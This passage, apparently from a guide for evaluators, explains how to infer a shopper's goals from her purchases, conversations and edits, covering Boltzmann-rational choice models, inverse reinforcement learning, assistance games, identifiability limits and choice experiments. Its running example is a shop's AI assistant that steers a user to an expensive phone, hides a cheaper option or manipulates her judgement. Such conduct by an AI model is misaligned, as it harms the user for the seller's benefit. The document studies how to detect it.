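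The list of candidate goals also affects the answer. To allow for mixed goals, the evaluator could consider five values of *w*, the weight on cost: 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. If β is 2 and each weight is equally likely beforehand, the probability after the expensive purchase is 0.64 that she cares more about the camera, 0.20 that she cares equally about both, and 0.16 that she cares more about cost. Steering her to the expensive phone then has an expected effect of about +0.40 on her goals, compared with +0.76 when the list has only the two extreme goals.

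### The formal problem

A single purchase is a simple case. Most choices affect what a person can do later, and the usual way to describe this is a *Markov decision process*. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out its parts, which for the phone might be:

- *States*: the situations she can be in, such as having a broken phone and £9,000 saved.
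- *Actions*: what she can do in each state, such as buying either phone, repairing the old one or waiting.
- A *transition function*: the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A repaired phone may break again next month.
- An *initial state distribution*: the probability of starting in each state.
- A *reward function*, R: how good each step is for her. The evaluator doesn't know this one.
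- A *discount rate*, γ, between 0 and 1: how much a reward still counts after one step of delay. With a low γ, a flat three years away hardly affects today's choice.

Her *policy*, π, gives the probability that she takes each action in each state. The inverse problem is to recover her reward function, R, from π when the other parts are known or partly known. In practice, the evaluator sees only a handful of her actions, not her whole policy. Several reward functions usually fit, and a wrong model of her behaviour can lead the evaluator to choose the wrong one.

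To link actions to goals, the behavioural models use the value of an action, written Q*(s, a). This is the reward she can expect from taking action *a* in state *s*, plus the discounted value of doing as well as possible from then on:

Q*(s, a) = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γ × the highest Q* available in the next state, s′].

Skalse and Abate find that most work in the field relies on one of three behavioural models.

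The *optimal* model assumes she takes only actions with the highest Q*. It is simple but brittle, because buying one expensive phone completely rules out lowest cost as her goal. If she later buys a cheap one, neither of the two goals can explain both purchases.

The *Boltzmann-rational* model is the one in the worked example, with Q* in place of utility:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / the sum of exp(β Q*(s, a′)) over all available actions a′.

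She can take any action, but she takes better ones more often, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

Under *maximum causal entropy*, she maximises her expected reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for keeping her choices random. Her choices again follow a softmax (the exponential rule above), with 1/α in place of β. But a Boltzmann-rational person values each option as if she will act perfectly afterwards, while a maximum-entropy person allows for her own later randomness. Skalse and Abate give the example of a direct train route and one that is slightly faster if the traveller makes every connection. Someone who knows she makes mistakes may prefer the direct train. For a one-off choice between two phones, the two models give the same probabilities.

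### What β means and how to estimate it

β is often called the rationality coefficient, but a low value doesn't have to mean that someone is foolish. It covers haste, inattention and anything she cared about that the evaluator left out of the reward function. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes one justification for the model. If someone starts out indifferent between her options and can spend only a limited effort on finding out which is best, her best policy is a Boltzmann one, and β reflects the size of that effort. The same woman could then have a high β for a phone she researched for a week and a low one for a phone she bought in her lunch hour.

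Her choices alone don't reveal β, because the formula contains only the product of β and utility. Doubling every utility and halving β gives exactly the same predictions. To estimate β, the evaluator therefore needs choices made for a goal it already knows, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, did this by asking people to act on a reward function they were given and finding the β that best fitted their responses. They used four reward functions, with five responses for each.

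For phones, the evaluator could ask the user to shop for an imaginary friend who cares only about price. If she picks the right phone 88 times in 100, β is the logarithm of 0.88/0.12, which is about 2. If she picks it 62 times in 100, β is about 0.5. The figure is rough because the task is odd and no money is at stake.

It is safer to guess β too low than too high. Suppose a shopper whose real goal is lowest cost bought her last phone after misreading the price. An evaluator who assumed a β of 5 would give that goal a probability below 1%, while one who assumed 0.5 would give it 38%. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a bad choice, the likelihood of the person's true goal falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If she never makes mistakes, her true goal remains among the best explanations whatever β the evaluator assumes, although with a low β the evaluator needs to see more choices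 to become confident. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in simulated grid worlds, and adds that most current Bayesian methods still require the designer to set β by hand.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that the best kind of evidence depends on β. When people act very erratically, asking them to compare two options reveals more about their goals than watching them carry out a task.

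The Boltzmann model treats duplicates as new options, a well-known flaw that the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960. Suppose the expensive phone had come in black and in white, and the user didn't care about colour. With β at 2, if she bought the black one, the posterior probability that she wants the best camera would be 0.81 instead of 0.88, although she has done nothing different. Before counting options, the evaluator should group those that differ only in ways she doesn't care about.

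### From optimal agents to inverse planning

Rudolf Kalman posed an early version of the inverse problem in 1964, when he asked which objectives would make a given control system optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem into artificial intelligence in 2000. They assumed that the agent acts optimally and saw that many reward functions would fit the observed behaviour, including one that gives zero reward for everything. They therefore preferred reward functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

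People don't always choose optimally, and within a few years several groups were using models that allow for mistakes. In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir combined the Boltzmann model with Bayes' rule to give a probability for every reward function instead of a single best guess. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced the maximum-entropy method in 2008 and applied it to the routes of taxi drivers. Many different patterns of driving would match the drivers' average use of, say, motorways. The method picks the most random of these patterns to avoid assuming more than the data require. Ziebart's 2010 causal version handles cases where people have to act before they know how things will turn out.

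Cognitive scientists have used much the same mathematics to model how people understand each other. In 2007, Chris Baker, Joshua Tenenbaum and Rebecca Saxe proposed that people do this by *inverse planning*, which means imagining how someone would act on each possible goal and comparing that with what she does. In their experiments, people watched an animated figure move around obstacles and judged where it was heading, and a Bayesian model gave similar answers. This approach uses the whole path as evidence as well as the final choice, so if the user walked past a discount phone shop on her way to a camera specialist, the detour also helps to identify her goal.

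Someone still has to come up with the candidate goals. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes hypotheses about a person's taste in restaurants and estimates how she would act under each. The method then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis as she walks towards a restaurant. Some of the restaurants are closed, and walking past a closed one is weak evidence about her tastes.

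### When the person knows the assistant is learning

In all these methods, the person acts as if nobody were learning from her. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, she knows that an assistant is trying to work out her goal. The setting is now usually called an *assistance game*. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a game in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function at the start. The assistant can base its actions on everything the two have done so far, but not on the goal itself.

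This gives the assistant a reason to learn what she wants, and gives her a reason to show it. She might sort the shop's page by price before asking anything, just to show the assistant that money is tight. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls the best pair of strategies *pedagogic* on her side, meaning she picks actions partly for what they convey, and *pragmatic* on the assistant's, meaning it reads them as deliberate signals. But if she sorted by price to find the most expensive phone, an assistant that took this as a signal of thrift would be confidently wrong. Some alignment researchers doubt the value of pragmatic assistants for this reason.

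Until recently, assistance games were tiny, with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in a version of Minecraft. The assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan, and there are more than 10^400 possible plans. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, since most guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns separately to predict the goal and the person's next action, then plans with both predictions. With a simulated partner, it built about 26% of the house and cut the partner's actions from 245 to 179. Human players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The players were especially impressed that when they broke one misplaced block, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

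The same project tested how well behavioural models predicted the moves of real players. Simulated builders that maximised reward, including one that approximated Boltzmann rationality, built faster than people and predicted their moves badly. Models trained on recordings of five people predicted moves far better. An evaluator who has records of how real customers shop should therefore test the exponential formula against those records before relying on it.

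*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both players to learn from repeated play. Over many rounds, their average result approaches at least 63% of the best possible result.

Assistance games assume that the assistant has the same goals as the user. An evaluator can't assume this about a shop's assistant, because that is what the evaluation is testing. The framework still helps interpret the evidence, because a user who knows the assistant is learning from their clicks may click to show it what they want as much as to choose something.

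### Goal inference by language models

Nobody can write a reward function for everything a person might ask a chatbot to do. Language models can handle goals written as ordinary sentences, and an evaluator might use one to infer users' goals from thousands of histories. How well the model infers them depends on the kind of behaviour it is given.

#### Choices in a conversation

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models act as booking assistants for 624 simulated travellers. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the traveller preferred. The flights differed in departure time, length, stops and price. An exact Bayesian calculation picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and human volunteers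 in the assistant's role from 39% to 47%, where guessing would give 33%. (The task comes from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), in which the model learned from what travellers said as they booked.)

Qiu and colleagues then trained smaller models to copy the Bayesian calculation's recommendations, including its early mistakes. This worked better than training them on the correct answers. Gemma 2 9B reached 76% with the Bayesian training, compared with 61% with the other method. The skill carried over to hotels and to shopping for real products.

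Accuracy was lower when the travellers were 500 real people, because their choices didn't always match their stated preferences. The untrained models did well in the first round but didn't improve after it. They were mostly relying on common tastes, and Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* gives the example of assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. That assumption suits a woman saving for a flat but not the wedding photographer, and an evaluator who tested only on typical customers would never notice the problem. These models are now well behind the best ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but it is still worth testing on unusual customers.

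A model can also hold information about a goal without using it. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined the internal activity of the flight models. The model with Bayesian training agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. But the second model's internal activity contained more information about the traveller's preferences than it used in its recommendations. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports a similar gap across six models. A simple classifier could identify a sender's purpose from a model's internal activity even when the message never stated it, but the model's reply sometimes addressed only the literal words. So a poor recommendation doesn't show that the model failed to infer the user's goal.

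#### Plans with missing goals

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave models a simulated person's plan and an incomplete list of her goals, and asked for the complete list. The plans came from 500 standard planning puzzles, and the person was mistaken about some facts. Qwen3.5-27B, generally the strongest model, named 88% of the goals in puzzles about planetary rovers, but got the whole list right in only 52% of them. In puzzles about satellites, it named 74% of the goals and got 12% of the lists right. Missing even one goal matters when judging whether an assistant undermined a user, because that goal may be the one the assistant set back. For example, an evaluator who knows that a user wants a working phone and clear pictures, but not that she wants to leave the deposit alone, will reach the wrong verdict about an assistant that uses the deposit.

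#### Edits

People also reveal what they want when they correct a draft. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 medical encounters in which an AI tool drafted notes and clinicians edited them. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained something the model could not have known, such as an observation that nobody had recorded. When they trained models on simulated edits of this kind, the models began to add unsupported content. Removing those edits and edits that reflected one clinician's personal style largely prevented this, while keeping much of the benefit of training on edits.

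An evaluator can make the same mistake. If the user changes "under £300" to "under £800" in the assistant's shopping list, she may care more about cameras than the evaluator thought, or her employer may have offered to pay. The best way to learn from edits is also unclear. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares several training methods and finds that none is always best.

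#### Clicks and screens

Action logs cover more of a person's life than conversations do, but they are harder to interpret. In *Small Models, Big Results*, Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) used recordings of people doing set tasks on websites and phones, typically in five to seven steps. One model summarised each step, and another turned the summaries into a statement of the person's goal. The score combined the share of stated facts that were correct with the share of true facts the model found. A small Gemini model using this method scored 0.75 on the web tasks, slightly above a much larger model's 0.73. Both scored about 0.63 on the phone tasks.

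Early versions speculated too freely about people's motives, so Cohen and colleagues gave the model a separate field for speculation and discarded what it wrote there. They cite earlier work in which human readers of the same logs agreed in only 80% of web tasks and 76% of phone tasks. A reader may see from a log that someone chose a flight but not whether she chose it for the price or the departure time. In one case, the task was to delete all emails from a certain sender, but there were none, so nothing in the log indicated the goal.

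Other papers report accuracy in a similar range. In *Act2Intention* (2026), the best closed model correctly categorized 48.5% of phone users' intentions. In *GUIDE* (2026), several models picked the right intention from a screen recording over 60% of the time, but did worse when they had to reject every wrong answer consistently. Their accuracy rose as they were shown more of the recording.

An evaluator benefits from knowing which guesses about a user's goals to trust. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that monitors what someone does on a computer and generates statements about them, each with a confidence score. A wedding invitation on the screen might produce "is invited to a friend's wedding" with high confidence and "needs to rent a suit" with less. When 18 people judged the statements drawn from their own email,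 they rated 76% as accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. An evaluator could keep only the high-confidence statements, but would lose some of the deeper guesses about what a person is trying to achieve.

### What the evaluator can see and what the assistant can see

The evaluator and the assistant have different evidence about the user. With her permission, the evaluator can look at her purchases from other shops and at later events, such as whether she returned the phone. The evaluator can also compare her with similar customers who never used the assistant, rerun the conversation with details changed, and find out how much the shop earns on each phone. If the model's weights are available, its internal activity may show whether it had inferred her goal.

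The assistant can ask the shopper a question while the answer can still affect what it recommends. The shop may also give it her browsing history, her basket and notes from earlier chats, which don't appear in a transcript of the conversation alone. The evaluator should ask the shop for a record of everything the assistant received, because without it a recommendation based on good evidence may look like a guess.

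It makes sense to calculate two posteriors, one from all the evidence and one from only what the assistant had. Suppose the assistant knew about one earlier purchase, the expensive phone. With an even prior and β at 0.5, the goal "best camera" had a probability of 0.62. The evaluator also finds four purchases from other shops in which the user chose the cheaper, plainer option. Including these, with the same β, gives "lowest cost" a probability of 0.82. So the £700 phone probably undermined her goals, although the assistant's evidence slightly favoured "best camera". The assistant is still partly at fault, because 0.62 is close to a guess, £500 of her money was at stake, and it could have asked about her budget.

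## What behaviour cannot reveal about goals

An evaluator who sees enough of a user's purchases can become almost certain of her goal and still be wrong. Different goals can lead to the same behaviour, and the evaluator's model of how she chooses may be inaccurate. Because nobody observes her goals or her mistakes directly, the evaluator may be unable to distinguish a user who pursues one goal well from one who pursues the opposite goal badly.

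### Different goals that predict the same purchases

A goal is *partially identifiable* if complete knowledge of a person's behaviour still leaves several reward functions that fit it. Skalse and Abate work out which ones remain under each of the three standard behavioural models. For a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy person, two kinds of change to the reward function make no difference to behaviour:

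- *Potential shaping* moves reward between earlier and later steps. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), and the new reward for going from s to s′ is the old reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).
- *S′-redistribution* moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

Any change that isn't a combination of these two alters what the person does.

Suppose a cheap phone would let a user finish saving for a deposit on a flat sooner, while an expensive one would give her a better camera straight away. If she chooses the cheap phone, she may care about the flat, or she may enjoy being thrifty.

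| What she cares about | Cheap phone, reward now | Cheap phone, reward later | Expensive phone, reward now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flat | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Being thrifty | 4 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose also that she is impatient, with a discount rate γ of 0.4. If she cares about the flat, the cheap phone is worth 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 to her. If she enjoys thrift, it is also worth 4. The expensive phone is worth 5 in both cases, so both goals predict the same purchases with the same frequency, whatever β is. (Potential shaping turns the top row into the bottom one if Φ is 10 once she has bought the cheap phone and 0 in every other state.)

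This matters if the evaluator judges the purchase by her reflective aim, and on reflection she would want to be more patient. With a γ of 0.9, the cheap phone is worth 9 to her if she cares about the flat, but still only 4 if she enjoys thrift. An assistant that sold her the expensive phone undermined her in the first case and helped her in the second, and further purchases of the same kind wouldn't show which case applies.

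S′-redistribution causes problems when the consequences of a choice change. Suppose half of the shop's refurbished phones break within a year. One customer gets a reward of 2 from a phone that lasts and 0 from one that breaks. Another gets 1 either way, because he only wants something cheap. Both value a refurbished phone at 1 on average, so they buy it equally often. If the shop improves its testing so that only one phone in ten breaks, a refurbished phone is worth 1.8 to the first customer and still 1 to the second. An assistant that then steered both customers to a different phone, worth 1.5 to each, would undermine only the first.

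Often the ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and Abate show that, under the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, all the reward functions that behaviour cannot rule out rank every policy in the same order, as long as the environment and the discount rate stay the same. An evaluator could therefore use any of them to judge which of two phones served the user better, in conditions like those of the user's earlier purchases and at the user's own level of patience. But this result assumes unlimited data and a correct behavioural model.

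An optimal shopper's choices reveal less about her preferences than a Boltzmann-rational shopper's, because they show only which option she ranks first. If she always buys the cheapest of three phones, the evaluator learns nothing about how she ranks the other two. If the cheapest sells out and the assistant talks her out of the £400 phone and into the £700 one, the evaluator can't tell from her past purchases whether that undermined her goals. A Boltzmann-rational shopper would sometimes have bought her second choice, and those purchases would have revealed the ranking.

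All three standard models assume that people discount the future exponentially, by the same factor at every step. Behavioural research suggests that *hyperbolic* discounting fits people better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then more slowly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership, with k set to 1. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefits 30, each one step after the last. Before joining, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the new member doesn't exercise.

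A *naive* person joins a gym and never exercises. A *sophisticated* person foresees this and doesn't join, which an evaluator might mistake for a lack of interest in fitness. A *resolute* person joins and sticks to the plan. Skalse and Abate prove that for noisy versions of all three, in almost any environment, reward functions that fit unlimited observations of behaviour can still disagree about what the person should do under exponential discounting, the only kind that keeps preferences consistent over time. So an evaluator can't learn from behaviour alone what a hyperbolic discounter would choose if her preferences were consistent.

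### Errors in the behavioural model

Every behavioural model of a real person is wrong to some degree (*misspecified*, in the technical term), so it helps to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give exact conditions:

- The Boltzmann model still identifies the best policies for a person if she takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often.
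- It gets the full ranking of policies right only if the error is confined to the value of β.
- The maximum-entropy model likewise gets the full ranking right only if the error is confined to its own randomness weight, α.
- The optimal model tolerates no error at all.

A wrong but positive β is harmless because it only rescales the inferred rewards. β made a large difference in the earlier phone calculations because those used one purchase and two goals with fixed scores, whereas the theorem assumes unlimited data and allows rewards of any size.

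The condition that a person takes the best action most often is easy to break. Suppose that seven times out of ten, a shopper buys whichever phone the page lists first. When the page lists the wrong phone first, her most frequent choice is a mistake, and the Boltzmann model treats it as her preference.

Errors about patience are more serious. Suppose again that the expensive phone is worth 5 to the user now, that finishing the deposit is worth an unknown amount *D* one step later, and that she buys the expensive phone. If she chose optimally, γ*D* was at most 5. With her real γ of 0.4, *D* could be anything up to 12.5, but an evaluator who wrongly assumes a γ of 0.9 concludes that *D* is at most 5.6. If 0.9 is how patient she would want to be on reflection, the purchase went against her reflective aim only if *D* was above 5.6, which the evaluator has already ruled out. So an evaluator who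 assumes that she already acts as patiently as she would like to will always find that her purchases served her.

False beliefs have a similar effect. If she wrongly thinks the £200 phone will break within months, she may buy the expensive one to avoid paying twice. An evaluator who assumes she knows how reliable both phones are will conclude that she wanted the camera.

In theory, even tiny errors of these kinds can make the inferred reward function badly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both functions rank all policies identically. They prove that if the assumed discount rate or transition function is even slightly wrong, none of the standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5, which they describe as very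 large. Published estimates of human discount rates vary widely, so an evaluator is unlikely to get the rate exactly right.

They also find that very small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred goal. For example, if someone barely cares which phone she gets and buys the cheap one 51 times in 100, a recording error that changes 51 to 49 reverses her apparent preference.

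These worst-case results depend on allowing almost any reward function as a candidate. A short list of plausible goals may exclude the troublesome ones. If the list contains only "lowest cost" and "best camera", a small error in γ usually does little damage. However, the list then has to include her real goal.

### Options she never saw

The evaluator also has to know which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper, fuller packet will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

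The same mistake can reverse the verdict on the phone. Suppose the £200 model was far down the page when the user bought her previous phone, and she saw only phones at £700 and £900. She bought the £700 one because it was the cheapest she saw. The evaluator assumes she chose between the £200 and £700 phones. If β is 2 and the prior is even, the evaluator gives "best camera" a probability of 0.88. If the evaluator instead uses the two phones she saw, and the £900 one has the best camera, the same calculation gives "lowest cost" a probability of 0.88.

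Freedman and colleagues sort such errors into five classes, according to whether the person could have chosen the best option and how the assumed options overlap with the real ones. They tested each class with simulated people and robots in small grid worlds, and measured how much worse the robot did than it would have done with the right list. The median loss was zero in all five classes, but the average loss in the worst class was about nine times that in the next worst. The phone example belongs to the worst class, where the best option was missing from the real list, the real list contained something missing from the assumed one, and the person's choice could be the worst on the assumed list. When it was, the robot inferred the opposite of the truth.

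Their advice is to assume a large set of options when in doubt. If the evaluator lists all three phones, and only the best one for each goal scores 1, the £700 phone is equally likely under both goals. The posterior stays at 0.50, which is uninformative but better than being confidently wrong. The advice comes from toy worlds with mostly random lists of options, so a record of what was on her screen would be more useful than this assumption. The record would also show whether an assistant had hidden the cheap phone, which makes savers' choices look like those of camera enthusiasts.

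### Inferring goals and mistakes together

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that a person's goal and a behavioural model of her can't both be inferred from her behaviour without further assumptions. The paper describes a person as a pair (*p*, *R*). *R* is her reward function, and *p* is her *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all her skills, biases and mistakes. A pair fits her if *p*(*R*) is the policy she follows.

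Their first theorem is that any reward function at all can fit any policy. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that produces her actual policy whatever reward function it receives. Several very different pairs therefore fit a woman who buys an expensive phone:

| Planner | Reward function | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Does what she does, whatever the goal | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
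| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does, and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants anything but what she does, and always fails |
| A realistic planner, with some biases | A realistic mixture of goals | What most people would say about her |
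| The realistic planner, reversed | The realistic goals, reversed | She wants the opposite of what most people would say |

One could reply that some of these explanations are absurd, and that a sensible method would prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair.

1. Given any pair that fits, a program can apply the planner to the reward function and so produce her policy. This takes very little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
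2. A program that already has her policy needs only a few more lines to construct any of the top three pairs. Those pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code. Her real goals and their exact opposites are therefore about equally simple.
4. The realistic pair is probably more complex than the top three, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates.

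Armstrong and Mindermann prove steps 1 to 3 for any programming language that can express these basic operations briefly. They state step 4 only as a conjecture, but give good reasons for it. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a realistic planner would need to include that difference. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and can change their minds when someone argues with them. So a realistic account of her goals contains judgements that aren't in her behaviour. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity favours the absurd explanations. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

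More observation doesn't help either. Every pair in the table fits her whole policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. A real evaluator would learn more about that policy from a hundred more purchases, but still couldn't rule out any of the pairs.

#### Making β negative

The phone calculation is a small example of the reversal. With β at −2, the Boltzmann formula describes someone who usually picks the phone that doesn't suit her goal. In this example, the prior is even and she buys only expensive phones.

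| Assumption | P(best camera) after one purchase | P(best camera) after ten |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.88 | Above 0.99 |
| β = −2 | 0.12 | Below 0.01 |
| β is 2 or −2, equally likely | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A camera lover with a β of 2 and a bargain hunter with a β of −2 buy each phone with the same probability. An evaluator who can't rule out either learns no more about the user's goal from ten purchases than from one.

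Nobody thinks ordinary shoppers have a negative β, but their behaviour alone can't rule it out. A negative β can also fairly describe behaviour in particular settings. For example, customers who can't find the cancel button keep paying for a subscription they don't want, and under the usual model, each payment would count as evidence that they like it.

#### What this means for manipulation

Armstrong and Mindermann also apply their framework to manipulation. Once an evaluator has chosen a planner and a reward function, an AI system *overrides* a person's goals if it puts her in a situation where her actions score badly by that reward function. This is close to a goal-frustration definition and has the same weakness. Suppose a user buys cheap phones when she shops alone and expensive ones when the assistant talks to her. She may always want to save money, in which case the assistant disrupts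 her judgement. Or she may want to save money only when nobody is advising her, and judge well throughout. Both accounts fit everything she does, but the assistant manipulates her only if the first is true.

Their definition also has no natural baseline. They point out that an assistant that merely fails to make the user perfectly rational would count as overriding her goals. The evaluator still has to decide separately what would have happened without the assistant.

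### What can narrow the answer

People judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. An evaluator can write down such assumptions, such as "this user does better than chance at buying what she wants" or "a purchase she returned the next day was probably a mistake". The first is enough to rule out the reversed goals in the phone example. However, her behaviour can't confirm the assumption, and someone with different views about sensible shopping might reject it. Writing it down makes it easier to challenge than leaving it implicit in a formula.

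*Observing her in several environments* helps to separate goals that lead to the same behaviour in one of them. Haoyang Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining environments reduces the ambiguity about goals when behaviour follows a maximum-entropy policy. If the user gave up on buying a flat but still chose cheap phones just as often, that would suggest she enjoys thrift for its own sake. This method takes more data and requires her goals to stay the same across environments, which is doubtful after she has given up on a flat. It also cannot rule out the reversed pairs, which fit her behaviour in every environment.

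Another approach is to *model known biases*. In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman inferred people's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting. In one example, a man walks past a doughnut shop on his way towards a vegetarian café and ends up in the doughnut shop. If he had wanted doughnuts all along, he would have gone to another branch that was closer to where he started. A model that allows for temptation can infer that he was heading for the café and gave in. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues later tested many models of bias and found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that more accurate ones reduce them. But someone has to think of each bias in advance, and with a flexible enough list, an evaluator can attribute any purchase they dislike to a bias.

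In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data. One version of their method starts with a planner that is close to noisily rational and adjusts it to fit what people do. Another learns the planner from tasks where the researchers know the goal. For phones, the evaluator could reuse the task of shopping for an imaginary friend who cares only about price. If the user keeps picking the first phone on the page, even when it is expensive, the evaluator has found a bias without guessing it. This helps only if she makes the same mistakes with her own money. Shah and colleagues also had considerable practical difficulties, even in simulations.

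### Rerunning the inference

None of these remedies is complete, so an evaluator should repeat the inference under several behavioural models and see how much the answer changes. For example, the user's five earlier purchases were one expensive phone from this shop and four cheap ones from elsewhere. The original calculation, with β at 0.5 and an even prior, gave "lowest cost" a probability of 0.82. The evaluator might then learn that the phone the user bought was at the top of the page each time, and that two of the other shops may have had only the cheap phone in stock.

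| Behavioural model | P(lowest cost) |
|---|---|
| β = 0.5, as before | 0.82 |
| β = 2 | Above 0.99 |
| β = 0.5, and she is drawn to the first phone listed | 0.69 |
| β = 0.5, and two of the cheap purchases were no choice at all | 0.62 |
| β = 0.5, with both of these complications | 0.57 |
| β = −0.5 | 0.18 |

(For the pull of the first phone, the calculation adds 1 to the exponent of whichever phone is at the top.)

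The evaluator can still conclude that lowest cost is the more likely goal, because that holds in every row with a positive β. However, they should report the range from 0.57 to above 0.99 instead of the single figure of 0.82. Finding out what the two shops had in stock would help most, because it could rule out some of the lower figures.

The evaluator should run the same check on anything else the verdict depends on, particularly the discount rate, what she believed about the phones, and the list of candidate goals. The evaluator should also test how well each model predicts purchases set aside beforehand, and can reject any that do badly. A good score doesn't prove that the inferred goal is right, since the reversed pair would score just as well.

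The evaluator can rule out the last row of the table only by assumption. The write-up should state that the evaluator assumes the user is better than chance at getting what she wants, and that the verdict depends on this. Asking her about her goals requires a similar assumption, that people's answers to such questions are more often right than wrong.

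## Asking users what they want

A user saving for a flat and one who enjoys thrift may buy the same phones, but they would probably give different answers if an evaluator asked them why. Asking can also reveal plans that have not yet affected what a person buys. But people don't always have an answer ready, and the way an evaluator asks can change what they say.

### Questions, comparisons and choice experiments

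The quickest method is a *direct question*, such as "What do you need the phone for, and is there anything you'd like to avoid?" The user states her goal in her own words and sometimes adds a constraint nobody had thought to list, such as leaving the deposit account alone. The question works best at the start, before the evaluator has mentioned prices or cameras, and it may be enough when a single fact would decide the verdict. It reveals little about trade-offs, because she can truthfully answer that she wants to save money and take good photographs, which leaves *w*, the weight she puts on cost, unknown.

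In a *pairwise comparison*, the user chooses between two options, such as two phones shown side by side with their prices and sample photographs. Several comparisons yield a ranking. Comparisons suit people who recognise what they like more easily than they can describe it. However, if the more expensive phone always has the better camera, the comparisons can't show how much the camera alone is worth to her. Her past purchases have the same problem.

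A *choice experiment* avoids this problem by using invented phones whose features vary independently. Researchers in transport and marketing developed the method to predict demand for things that nobody could buy yet. It has four steps.

1. List the features that matter to buyers, such as price, camera, battery life and size, and give each feature a few levels.
2. Choose a small set of combinations. Four features with two, three, three and four levels make 72 possible phones, which is too many to show anyone.
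3. Ask her to pick her favourite from two or three of these phones at a time.
4. Fit a choice model, usually the exponential formula from the earlier calculations, to estimate how much each feature adds to a phone's utility.

The result is an exchange rate between the things she wants. Suppose her utility falls by 0.4 for every extra £100 she spends and rises by 1.2 for the better camera. She would pay up to £300 for that camera (1.2 ÷ 0.4 × £100). The shop's £700 phone costs £500 more than the £200 one, so an assistant that steers her to it leaves her £200 worse off by her own trade-offs. β multiplies both utility figures, so it cancels out and needs no separate estimate.

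A choice experiment takes a dozen or more choices per person, so it makes most sense when the verdict depends on a trade-off and the evaluator is studying many users. A small set of combinations works only if the features don't interact much. If she values a long battery life only in a small phone, the model's estimate of what battery life is worth to her may be wrong, and the error won't show in the data. People also spend imaginary money more freely than their own. The evaluator can reduce this problem by telling her at the start that one of her choices will be picked at random and she will actually buy that phone at that price.

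### Picking the next question

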